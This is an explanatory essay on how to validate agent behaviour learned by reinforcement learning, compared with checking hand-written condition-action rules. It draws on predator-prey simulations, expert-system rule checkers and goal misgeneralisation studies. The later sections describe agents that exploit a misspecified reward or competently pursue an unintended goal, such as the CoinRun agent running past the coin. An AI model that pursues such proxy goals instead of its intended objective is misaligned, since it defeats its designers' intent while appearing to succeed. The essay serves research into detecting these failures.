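# Validating behaviour learned by reinforcement learning, compared with inspecting condition-action rules

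## Rules, learned policies and the meaning of validation

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents, representing animals, households, drivers or burglars, for example, act and interact, producing patterns across the whole system. Traditionally, modellers specify the agents' behaviour with condition-action rules, which are instructions of the form "if this condition holds, do this" that the computer executes as written. Some modellers now use reinforcement learning instead. They define what counts as success, and the agents learn by trial and error how to achieve it.

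Olmez, Birks and Heppenstall (2022) wrote in *Learning Complex Spatial Behaviours in ABM* that there were "no systematic methods available to validate the behaviours that emerge" from reinforcement learning. They judged condition-action rules relatively easy to inspect, since the modeller wrote the action into the model and knows when it applies. Towards the end of the paper, they made the narrower claim that the literature had no agreed methods for identifying and interpreting what trained agents do, which could be true even if many methods existed.

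Both halves of the claim still largely hold. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), a study of language models playing a sustainability game, uses rule-based agents as a transparent benchmark because their behaviour can be traced directly to the parameters that set their preferences. For learned behaviour, *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still reports a lack of well-standardised metrics, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes validation as nascent for simulations whose agents are language models. These are passing remarks, not surveys of the field, so they mostly show how practitioners see their situation.

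### A predator with rules and prey without them

Olmez and colleagues built their model in Unity, a game engine. The environment is a flat, walled floor with barriers that block sight and movement. A predator hunts prey agents, which forage for "positive points" (blue spheres) and try to avoid "negative points" (red spheres). When a prey agent picks up a point, the point reappears somewhere else at random.

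The predator follows two written rules. It chases any prey in view, and otherwise it roams at random. Prey is in view when it is inside an 80-degree cone of fixed radius with no barrier in between. A reader can therefore say, without running the simulation, what the predator will do when a prey agent crosses that cone. The predator has written rules because training both kinds of agent would have taken too much computing power.

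The prey have no such rules, and describing how they act requires four terms. The *state* is the whole situation in the simulation at one moment, including the position of every agent, barrier and point. A prey agent receives only part of this information as its *observation*, which comes from ray-cast sensors that project lines outwards from the agent and register what they hit. An *action* is something the agent can do at a given step, in this case turn or move. A *policy* is the mapping from what an agent observes to what it does, however the modeller represents it. The predator's two rules and the prey's neural network are both policies. The network takes in the observation as a list of numbers, passes it through two hidden layers of 128 units each, and outputs a probability for each available action. Between those two layers alone there are 128 × 128 = 16,384 numerical weights, none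 of which is labelled with a behaviour such as hiding.

The modeller does write a *reward function* for the prey, a rule that gives the agent a number after each step. The prey receives +1 for a positive point, −0.2 for a negative point and −1 for being caught by the predator. Olmez and colleagues chose the smaller penalty for negative points because they reasoned that, if the two penalties were equal, prey might in some situations prefer to be caught.

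Training tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over a run with later rewards discounted:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a discount factor, which Olmez and colleagues set at 0.99. A capture 100 steps later therefore weighs about 0.37 as much as an immediate one. The discount factor thus partly determines how much a prey agent should mind a distant predator, though few readers would think to look for that assumption in a small technical setting.

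Learning is a loop. At first the network's weights are more or less arbitrary, and the prey behave poorly. The program records what each agent observed, what it did and what reward followed. After each batch of experience (10,240 steps in this model), the learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable in similar situations, and actions that turned out worse become less probable. The prey then act with the altered network while the program collects the next batch. Olmez and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from OpenAI that discourages large changes to an action's probability in any single update. They ran the loop for 580,000 steps in one version and 1,000,000 in others, then stopped adjusting the weights. The resulting network is a *learned policy*.

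Developers also use this loop to train large language models. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward is a score for the answer. The score may come from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The result is again a policy stored in weights, often billions of them.

Olmez and colleagues said beforehand that they hoped to see the prey evade the predator, forage, and use the environment to hide. They based these expectations on earlier research into predator and prey fish, and arranged the simulation to encourage the behaviours, with barriers for the prey to hide behind. But the list of expected behaviours appears only in the paper. The reward function has no term for hiding, so hiding increases the prey's reward only to the extent that it prevents captures without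 losing too many points.

### Why train agents at all

Rules are easier to read than learned policies, but one reason to give them up is that they tend to be narrow. Olmez and colleagues point out that modellers often derive rules from historical data, and that the resulting agents can reproduce only a limited set of behaviours, often tied to a particular period. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) gives the example of an economic model in which every household has a fixed savings rate, whereas real households notice patterns and adjust.

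Rules also take a lot of work to write, because a modeller who wants agents to cope with a changing environment has to anticipate the changes and write a rule for each. *The Emergence of Complex Behaviours in Agent-Based Models using Reinforcement Learning* (Olmez, 2023) is a doctoral thesis that reworks the predator-prey model. It recommends learning when programming every scenario is infeasible, and advises against it for static problems that simple rules can handle.

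The third reason, and the one that interests policy analysts most, is that rules are hard to justify. Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues (2020) observe in *Policy-focused Agent-based Modeling using RL Behavioral Models* that modellers do not necessarily check their behavioural rules against data, and that small changes to those rules can sometimes produce qualitatively different predictions for the whole system. This is a problem in models meant to inform vaccination or tax policy. Being able to read a rule does not help much if nobody can explain why it was chosen over a slightly different one.

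Their alternative is to specify what an agent can observe, what it can do and what it values, and to let learning determine the rest. This leaves the internal structure of decision-making open, which they consider an advantage. They argue that analysts usually care whether agents behave representatively, and that the mental process behind a real person's decision is often impossible to identify.

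This argument has some merit, but it depends on a demanding condition. Osoba and colleagues say that learned policies can represent real decision-making if the modeller knows, and can represent, what real people value. The modeller therefore has to justify the reward function instead of the rules, which is not obviously easier. Olmez, who went on to train simulated burglars and a simulated central bank, concedes in the thesis that it is hard to define a reward function that captures human behaviour in social processes like these. Even an analyst who cares only about behaviour still has to find out what that behaviour is.

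### Verification and validation

Simulation researchers had debated how to check models for decades before anyone used neural networks in them. Their two main terms are verification and validation. Balci (1997), in *Verification, Validation and Accreditation of Simulation Models*, gives the popular summary that verification is about "building the model right" and validation is about "building the right model". Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, defines the terms more exactly. Verification ensures that the computer program and its implementation are correct, and validation establishes that the model is accurate enough, within the domain it applies to, for its intended use.

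People have not always distinguished verification from validation. Sargent and Balci (2017), in *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, credit a 1968 paper by Fishman and Kiviat with perhaps the first clear definitions, and note that a well-known 1967 article had "verification" in its title but was about validation. By Balci's test, comparing a model's behaviour with that of the corresponding real system is validation, while checking that a model has been translated correctly from one form to another, such as from a flowchart into code, is verification.

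Verification and validation are easy to confuse when the agents learn. Under the heading "Model verification", Olmez's thesis lists code reviews, unit tests of the learning algorithm, fifty runs per experiment and statistical tests on the results. Code reviews and unit tests are plainly verification. But in the same section Olmez also treats rising cumulative reward as evidence that helps confirm the model's validity, which seems too generous. Rising reward means that training increased whatever the reward function counts. The prey could have earned more by hiding, fleeing, or ignoring the predator and eating faster, and the total would not show which. Elsewhere Olmez is more cautious, acknowledging that validation was limited in scope and that the agents' decision processes can be opaque.

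In Sargent's account of model building, a modeller first forms a *conceptual model*, a mathematical or logical description of the system, and checks that its theories and assumptions are reasonable. The modeller then writes the program and verifies it against the conceptual model. Finally, the modeller runs the program and checks whether its output is accurate enough, a step Sargent calls operational validation. The conceptual model already includes the predator's behaviour, so an ecologist could object to that behaviour before anyone wrote the program. For the prey, the conceptual model contains sensors, possible actions and rewards. Their behaviour doesn't exist until training has finished, so the ecologist can't examine it until operational validation.

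Some of the usual validation techniques are less useful once behaviour is learned. Balci separates static techniques, which examine a model's design and source code without running it, from dynamic ones, which run the model and study what happens. Reading the code works well for the predator. For the prey, it can confirm that the sensors and rewards are as described, but it won't show what the weights make the agent do. The many dynamic techniques still apply. Balci's catalogue lists more than 77 techniques of all kinds, including sensitivity analysis and extreme-input testing, which need only a model that runs. This makes the stronger wording of the 2022 claim, that no systematic methods were available, hard to accept. The weaker wording still holds, because a catalogue of general techniques is not an agreed procedure for learned behaviour.

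Dynamic checks are also limited. Balci states as a principle that complete testing of a simulation model is not possible. Sargent adds that a model may be valid under one set of experimental conditions and invalid under another, and that passing tests under many conditions does not guarantee that it will pass under all conditions.

Osoba and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a player in the minority game, where every player picks one of two options and those in the smaller group win. Its 300 opponents followed simple fixed strategies, and their combined choices formed a repeating, perfectly predictable pattern. The trained player learned to pick the winning side every time, but it did not always play optimally against newly drawn populations of the same kind, even though each was just as predictable. It had learned the pattern of its training population, and swapping the labels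 of the two options was enough to disrupt its play. Testing it only against the original 300 opponents would not have revealed this weakness.

### Three questions a modeller may be asking

"Is this agent's behaviour valid?" can mean at least three things:

- Does the agent do what I specified?
- Is that what I meant?
- Does it resemble the real system?

Verification checks whether an agent does what the modeller specified, so it requires a specification. The predator's rules provide one. The nearest equivalent for the prey is the reward function, which ranks outcomes but does not specify how the prey should behave. Better documentation does not supply the missing specification. *VISA* (2026), a protocol for describing agent-based models so that others can reproduce them, covers learned policies by recording their inputs, their outputs and how the modeller trained them, including the random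 seed. Another team could use this record to try to retrain the prey, but would still lack a statement of what the prey do when a predator appears. A modeller can write such a statement separately ("a prey agent that sees the predator moves away from it") and check the network against it, but training does not require this extra work.

Whether the behaviour is what the modeller meant is a separate question, and Balci's test does not classify it well. Asking whether the prey hide as intended involves no comparison with real fish, so by that test it isn't validation. It isn't a check on translation in the ordinary sense either, because the intention to have prey hide was never in the program. Older simulation work could leave this question unnamed because a modeller who writes rules by hand can put the intention straight into them, and readers can see the attempt even if it is done badly. Once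 a reward function and a training run stand between the intention and the behaviour, the question needs separate attention, and validation has to cover it alongside fitness for purpose.

How closely an agent must resemble the real system depends on the model's purpose. The review *Using Machine Learning for Agent Specifications in Agent-Based Models and Simulations* (2023) follows earlier work in distinguishing seven purposes, from prediction and explanation to illustration and social learning, and says that the purpose determines how a model should be validated. A predictive model needs accurate behaviour, but an illustrative model can be much less accurate. Olmez and colleagues class their model as illustrative and state that they were not trying to describe empirically validated predator-prey interactions.

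The answers can differ for a single agent. A prey agent might learn to tolerate captures because the foraging is good, as the prey that trained for longer seem to have done, since they collected more points and were caught more often. Such an agent does well by the reward function, but less well by the intention of its modellers, who wanted evasion. It does very badly as a model of a fish, because a capture in the model only cancels one positive point, whereas a real minnow that is caught dies.

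## What reading a set of rules can and cannot establish

Olmez and colleagues call condition-action rules relatively easy to inspect, but they do not spell out what an inspection involves. To inspect a set of rules, the reader lists the conditions in them, then checks that every combination of conditions leads to some action and that no combination leads to two incompatible actions. With a record of a run, the reader can also trace a puzzling action back to the rule that *fired*, meaning the rule whose condition held and whose action the program carried out. Finally, the reader can change one rule and predict the effect.

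### The predator's two rules

Olmez and colleagues describe a predator that moves at random until a prey agent enters its field of view. Their list of its condition-action rules differs slightly. One rule has the predator chase prey that is within view, and the other has it move randomly over the surface while the simulation is running.

The roaming rule always applies, because the simulation is always running when the program consults the rules. If no prey is in view, it is the only rule that applies. If prey is in view, the chasing rule applies too, and the predator's behaviour depends on a priority that the list doesn't include. The word "until" in the prose gives chasing priority, and presumably the program does too. But someone who had only the list could build a predator that chases, one that never chases because roaming takes priority, or one that does both at once and weaves towards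 its target, and prey would learn different things from each.

The list also doesn't specify which prey agent the predator chases when it can see two. It might be the nearest, the first one seen, or the first one the game engine returns. This could affect what the prey learn, since a predator that always chases the nearest prey agent gives each one a reason to keep another between itself and the predator.

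Reading the rules also reveals behaviour that they fully specify but that the modeller may not have thought about. Neither rule involves any memory so, read literally, they send the predator back to wandering as soon as a prey agent moves behind a barrier, instead of having it look round the corner. Hiding is therefore very effective in this model, mainly because the predator doesn't remember the prey.

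While watching a run, the modeller might see the predator turn away from visible prey. If the program records which rule fired at each step, the modeller can see from the record that the roaming rule fired when the chasing rule should have. The modeller can fix this by adding "if no prey is in view" to the roaming rule, and can predict that the change will affect the predator's behaviour only when it can see prey. So even two rules can be incomplete and in conflict, but the modeller can find these defects in a few minutes, mostly without running the program, and fix them easily.

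### Checking rules by machine

Builders of expert systems, which are programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, automated much of this work decades ago. In 1982 Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described a rule checker for ONCOCIN, a system that advised Stanford physicians on treating cancer patients in experimental protocols. It looked for four kinds of defect:

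- *Conflict*: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- *Redundancy*: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- *Subsumption*: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other always applies whenever it does.
- *Missing rules*: a situation calls for a result and no rule supplies one.

The checker first sorted the rules into groups that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs. For each group it found every condition that any of the rules used, made a table of all the combinations, and filled in which rules applied to each. In the published example, a system builder had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether this had broken anything. The group had seven rules for the dose of the drug cytoxan and three conditions, which gives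 eight combinations:

| Blood counts call for a lower dose | First cycle of chemotherapy | First cycle after significant radiation | Rules that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 80 (76 as default) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 667 and 67, same dose: redundancy |
| No | Yes | No | 76 as default |
| Yes | Yes | No | None: missing rule |
| No | No | Yes | 82 (76 as default) |
| Yes | No | Yes | 600 and 69, different doses: conflict |
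| No | No | No | 76 as default |
| Yes | No | No | None: missing rule |

The conflict was serious because the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, and rule 69 reduced the dose but rule 600 did not. In the two rows with no rule, the blood counts also called for a reduction, but the system could not recommend a dose.

Rules 80 and 76 also gave different doses in the same situation, but the checker did not count this as a conflict because the builders had labelled rule 76 a default, which ONCOCIN tried only after the ordinary rules had failed. Giving the predator's roaming rule the same label would repair it.

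Suwa and colleagues ran the checker regularly while they were building ONCOCIN, and it found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. The specialists and programmers found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules. But the checker could only flag possible defects, and someone who understood cancer treatment had to judge whether they mattered. Redundant rules may do no harm until someone edits one and forgets the other. A missing rule may be for a situation that can't occur. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe give the example of a pregnant male in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the article. They considered conflict the only defect involving two rules that was certain to be an error.

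### Chains of rules and the number of situations

ONCOCIN's checker compared rules that set the same quantity. But in many systems, the result of one rule is a condition of the next, so a contradiction may appear only at the end of a chain of rules. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a program for Lockheed's expert systems that also looked for circular chains of rules and unreachable clauses.

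Some contradictions also depend on facts about the world. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a review of these tools, gives the example of two rules which say that teaching assistants are staff and that enrolled teaching assistants are students. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but if the university's experts say that nobody can be both staff and a student, the rules contradict each other for any enrolled teaching assistant. A program can find this contradiction only if someone has told it that the two categories exclude each other.

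With n yes-or-no conditions, there are 2ⁿ possible situations to check, so ten conditions give 1,024 and 25 give more than 33 million. KB-Reducer, a tool from AT&T Bell Laboratories and later Boeing, works out which combinations of inputs lead to each conclusion. Each combination can require an input to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so there can be up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 850 billion for 25 inputs.

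In practice there were far fewer combinations to check, because people don't write rules that distinguish every possible one. Preece reports that KB-Reducer needed about 35,000 combinations and ten hours of computing to check one set of 570 rules. Boeing used a later version on seven of its systems and found various faults. None of the seven came close to the worst case, though the tool still needed a lot of computing. Another program, COVER, found faults in systems from Bell Canada, NASA and others. Its simplest checks, such as looking for conditions that nothing could satisfy, were the most productive.

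COVER saved time by checking only combinations of conditions that the rules already connected. If whoever wrote the rules never realised that two conditions were related, COVER might therefore not detect that a rule joining them was missing. Preece regards this as a fundamental limitation of all such programs, since they examine the rules as written and cannot draw on knowledge of the real world. A predator that flees from any prey in view and otherwise roams would pass every check described so far. Its rules are verified in the sense that they are complete and consistent, but they do not produce the behaviour anyone would intend for a predator.

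### What happened to XCON

The best-documented large system of readable rules is XCON, originally called R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to turn customers' orders for VAX computers into complete, workable configurations. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recounts building it at Carnegie Mellon University. The prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. By September it had about 750, because handling special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

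Digital formally validated R1 by giving it the 50 most recent orders and having six experts examine the results, not by reading its 750 rules. The experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Readable rules seem to have helped mainly with these fixes. When an expert objected to a configuration, McDermott could work out with the expert which situation R1 had handled badly, and write a rule for it.

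R1 often had several applicable rules at once, as the predator does. OPS, the language it was written in, automatically preferred a rule that matched more of the current data, on the assumption that it was a special case of the other. This is sensible, but it means nobody can tell what a rule does by reading that rule alone. If a programmer adds a more specific rule, an older one stops firing in some situations although its text has not changed. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, argue that making such priorities explicit makes rules more predictable. They also trace much of the difficulty of large rule sets to rules whose function nobody has clearly specified.

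Maintenance became the main problem. Polit, writing from inside Digital in *R1 And Beyond*, reports that the company's team needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could maintain XCON, which by then had about 1,000 rules. Most of the team were engineers without expertise in AI, and none of them knew the programming language, so in practice they could not read the rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the later total at 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is roughly 60 changed rules a week, so a complete reading would have been out of date before anyone finished it. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change.

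In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) considered the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of R1's design. The knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, and Digital divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise. Wright's and Yen's groups were both presenting designs that competed with XCON, so they had some reason to stress its troubles. But Digital evidently saw the problem too, since it developed a new rule language and began rewriting XCON in it.

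### From the written rule to the simulation

Agent-based models can raise two further difficulties, even when they have very few rules. First, the code the computer runs may differ from the rule in the article. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) defines an error as a mismatch between what a model is and what its developer believes it to be. Second, a significant result may come from an assumption the developer thought was unimportant, such as the shape of the grid or the order in which agents act. The paper calls such a result an artefact. Artefacts are harder to find by reading, because the code does exactly what the developer wanted.

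Edmonds and Hales (2003) came across both kinds of problem in *Replication, Replication and Replication*. They rebuilt a well-known model of cooperation, in which each agent carries a numerical tag and helps another agent if the difference between their tags is no greater than the helper's tolerance. Their two independent versions, written from the published description, agreed with each other but not with the published results. The discrepancy came from the reproduction step, in which the agent with the higher score leaves offspring. The description did not make clear what happens in a tie.

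Under the published rule, agents with identical tags always help each other, because a difference of zero can't exceed any tolerance. After matching the original model, Edmonds and Hales required the difference to be strictly less than the tolerance, so that an agent with zero tolerance could refuse everyone, and the high level of cooperation disappeared. A reader could have found the published rule in the original article, but would have been much less likely to guess how much the cooperation depended on that detail.

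The other difficulty is that a model's behaviour can be hard to predict from its rules, even when the code matches the description perfectly. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, one of the earliest agent-based models, places households of two groups on a grid, and a household moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even when every household would be content to be in the minority, the two groups usually end up in largely separate areas. The rule contains no error and takes one sentence to state, but few people would predict this result from reading it.

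If a modeller widens the predator's field of view from 80 degrees to 120, the predator will certainly chase in some situations where it used to roam. It may not catch more prey, however, because prey retrained against the new predator might stay closer to the barriers. The modeller would have to run the simulation to find out whether the catch increases.

### How well people read rules

Experiments suggest that a model's size and layout greatly affect how well people understand it. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based…*, report how well people answered questions about small models presented as tables, trees of yes-or-no questions, or written rules. People were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables, the format ONCOCIN's builders also preferred. Larger models made people slower and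 less accurate in every format.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues gave people sets of rules and varied the sources of complexity. Participants had to work out the output for a given case, check a proposed output, or say whether a change to the case would alter the output. They took longer with longer rule sets, and newly defined intermediate concepts slowed them down more than extra length did. Questions about changes to a case were the hardest. This is discouraging for inspection, because predicting the effect of a change is one of the main things modellers want to do with rules. The tasks were also far easier than maintaining XCON, where a reader had to find the relevant rules among thousands before reasoning about them.

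In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) argues that one meaning of a "transparent" model is that a person could take the inputs and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. By this standard, a model's size matters more than its type, and no type is transparent in itself. An unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

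This seems right about working through the whole model, and XCON bears it out. But Lipton also identifies a separate kind of transparency, in which a person can understand what each part of a model means, and large rule sets can keep this. An engineer tracing one bad configuration needs the rules that fired on that order and can ignore most of the thousands of others. The engineer can then edit one of those rules and run a program to look for new conflicts. KB-Reducer could check 570 rules, too many for anyone to hold in mind at once, because it could compare each rule's conditions with those of other rules. The prey's network offers no such starting point, and changing a single weight may slightly alter the prey's behaviour in a great many situations.

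This advantage depends on the reader understanding the conditions, as they would with "prey in view". A program can just as easily check a condition such as "sensor 14 reads less than 0.37 and sensor 15 reads more than 0.52", and a modeller can trace an action back to it, but the modeller may still not realise that the agent is hiding. Rules that a program extracts from a learned policy can easily look like this, since the policy's inputs are often raw sensor readings.

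## How the intended behaviour gets lost between the reward and the trained network

To train an agent, a modeller writes a reward function, builds a training environment and runs a learning algorithm, which produces the network's weights. The intended behaviour can be lost at any of these steps. The reward function and the environment are readable, often more readable than a long list of rules, but together they can leave much of the agent's behaviour undetermined.

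### What the reward function leaves open

A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, which Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write in the usual way as:

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ]

The sum in brackets is the discounted return from one run, and E averages it over all the runs the policy might produce, since starting positions and other details vary at random. J therefore reduces the agent's behaviour across those runs to a single number, and two policies with the same number are equally good under the objective.

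Prey that an ecologist would regard as very different can earn the same total reward. The prey received +1 for a blue sphere, −0.2 for a red one and −1 for being caught. Olmez and colleagues did fifty runs with prey that had trained for a million steps. On average, the prey collected 779 blue spheres and 707 red ones and were caught 73 times, which gives an undiscounted score of about 565. Prey that were never caught would earn about the same score by collecting 707 spheres of each colour.

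All the modeller can read in this reward function is a set of exchange rates between spheres and captures.

### When the exchange rates are wrong

Sometimes an agent scores well on its reward function by doing something the modeller did not want. Researchers call this *reward misspecification*. The prey's behaviour looks like an example, although Olmez and colleagues do not describe it that way.

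The modellers wanted prey to avoid red spheres, but even after the longer training the prey picked up about nine red spheres for every ten blue ones. This is unsurprising given the reward function, because a prey agent that takes one of each still gains 0.8 points. Going round a red sphere is worthwhile only if the detour loses the agent less than 0.2 points of foraging reward. It is also possible, given only the totals, that the prey had never properly learned to tell the colours apart.

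The other problem is that captures rose from 55 to 73 when the prey trained for a million steps instead of 580,000. But blue spheres rose from 327 to 779 and the score from 207 to 565, which is a clear improvement by the reward function. The longer-trained prey were not necessarily worse at evasion either, since they suffered fewer captures per blue sphere.

A modeller can catch some of this by reading. Anyone could have worked out the 0.8 before training began. It is harder to foresee how much the prey would forage, and therefore how many captures their foraging would offset.

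### A coin that never moves

Behaviour can also go wrong when the reward function is correct. For example, consider an agent in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent can step left or right, and stays put if it walks into an end wall. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a coin, which ends the run, and nothing otherwise. In training, the coin is always in cell 5, and the agent starts in one of the other four cells at random.

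Consider two policies, "go to the coin" and "go right". With γ at 0.99, an agent starting next to the coin gets a return of 1, and one starting four cells away gets 0.99³, or about 0.970. Averaging over the four starting cells gives 0.985 for both policies. The table shows what happens when the coin moves and the agent again starts in one of the other cells at random:

| Cell with the coin | Return of "go to the coin" | Return of "go right" |
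|---|---|---|
| 5 (as in training) | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.743 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.985 | 0 |

An agent that goes right still finds the coin whenever it starts to the left of the coin. A tester who always started the agent in cell 1 would see no difference between the two policies, wherever the coin was.

There are far more than two candidates. With five places for the coin and four for the agent, there are 20 situations, and a deterministic policy chooses left or right in each. Training covers only the four situations with the coin in cell 5. Going right is best in those four, and the choices in the other 16 have no effect on the training return. So 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies tie for the highest training return, and only one of them always heads straight for the coin.

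The modeller can read all of the reward function and the training environment and find no mistake in either. Which of the tied policies emerges depends on the learning algorithm and the network. A network uses the same weights in every situation, so what it learns with the coin in cell 5 also affects what it does when the coin is elsewhere. "Go right" is easy to learn because it doesn't depend on where the coin is.

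### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of experiment in CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so that it would have to learn general skills instead of memorising a few routes.

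Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations because that goal fitted the training situations as well as the intended one. The CoinRun agent kept its skill and used it to go to the wrong place, unlike an agent that loses its skill in a new situation and gets stuck or dies. An agent can make a similar substitution without showing it in ordinary play. For example, one trained on the game Pong tracked its opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

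"Run to the end" could mean heading for the wall or simply moving right. To find out which the agent was doing, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. During training, PPO improves the policy using a *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect from each state. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, whether or not a coin was there. A modeller who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would therefore have wrongly concluded that it was heading for the wall.

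Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to go to coins anywhere even when training varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of the level. But a modeller has to notice the ambiguity before thinking to move the coin.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from reward misspecification by how the agent scores. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent scores badly by the original reward function once the situation changes, whereas a misspecified reward gives the unintended behaviour a high score. A tester who finds the right levels can therefore detect the CoinRun agent's failure from its reward, but no number of extra levels would expose the prey's failure this way, because its reward function still gives a high score when the reward gained offsets the penalty for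 being captured.

### How often the difference has to appear in training

The 2% figure does not apply generally. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In one kind, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. For each kind, they varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and an easier substitute called for different behaviour. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the intended goal only when that share reached about 10% in two kinds of maze and about 1% in the third.

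They also prove that a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose the corridor's coin is in cell 1 in one training run out of a hundred. "Go right" fails in those runs, which lowers its average return from 0.985 to about 0.975. Real training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best return, it may stop at "go right". More generally, training can settle on the wrong goal if the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the accepted shortfall in return. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

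Their solution is to choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best return possible on a level and the return the agent gets. A mouse that heads for the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the training program gives it more of those levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels were separating levels. The weaker versions failed when such levels were rarer, and the best possible return was difficult to estimate in the most complex maze. The method also requires a reward function that is correct in the unusual levels and a program that can generate those levels.

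### What agents do where training was silent

Agents often behave quite consistently in situations where training didn't establish what they should do. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. They then put each agent in new mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

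These choices were consistent, even though no reward had determined them. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when the second no longer rewarded them, and reversing the stages could change an agent's preferences considerably. A modeller who retrains an agent with a new reward function therefore needs to know the old one too, because the goals the agent has kept cannot be identified from the new one.

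Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents. But in one of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues used, an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. So a modeller can't assume that agents in different environments will resolve an ambiguity in the same way. Brown and Young built a fairly accurate method for predicting such preferences from an agent's training history, but so far it applies to simple mazes with one or two training stages.

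### Training the same agent twice

Training again with the same reward function, environment and settings produces a different network, because the initial weights and many of the agent's early actions are random. A number called the *seed* determines these random choices.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016), so anyone comparing them might have concluded that the groups had used different algorithms.

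Newer work shows that runs can earn similar returns and still behave differently. Hussing and colleagues trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each, and found large differences in behaviour between runs with high returns. On one task, a simulated cheetah began with a small hop in one run, a walk in another, and a medium hop followed by a larger jump in a third. Their training method reduced the differences between policies about a hundredfold, though at its strictest setting it lowered performance by roughly 5% with one base algorithm and over 10% with another. Consistent runs make an agent easier to study, but the agent could still go past the coin in every run.

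The training score may not show which run has turned out well. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports on agents that learned to reach assigned goals. Two runs had similar success rates in training, 0.39 and 0.37, but their success rates in evaluation were 0.67 and 0.39.

This variation makes it hard to tell whether a change to the reward function has worked. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward functions with three training runs each, and the results varied more between runs than between reward functions. For one reward function, the measured effect changed sign between seeds. If a modeller adjusts the penalty for captures, retrains once and sees more hiding, the new seed may be the cause.

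The prey results have this weakness because Olmez and colleagues trained only one network for each condition. They tested each network fifty times, which shows how much results vary between simulations using the same network. The difference in captures between the shorter and longer training is very unlikely to be due to chance in those tests, but chance during training could explain part of it.

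### Several agents learning at once

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. There may be several equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are equally safe whether both keep left or both keep right, so a reward for avoiding collisions does not specify which side to use. If the drivers learn by trial and error, chance events early in training may determine which convention they adopt.

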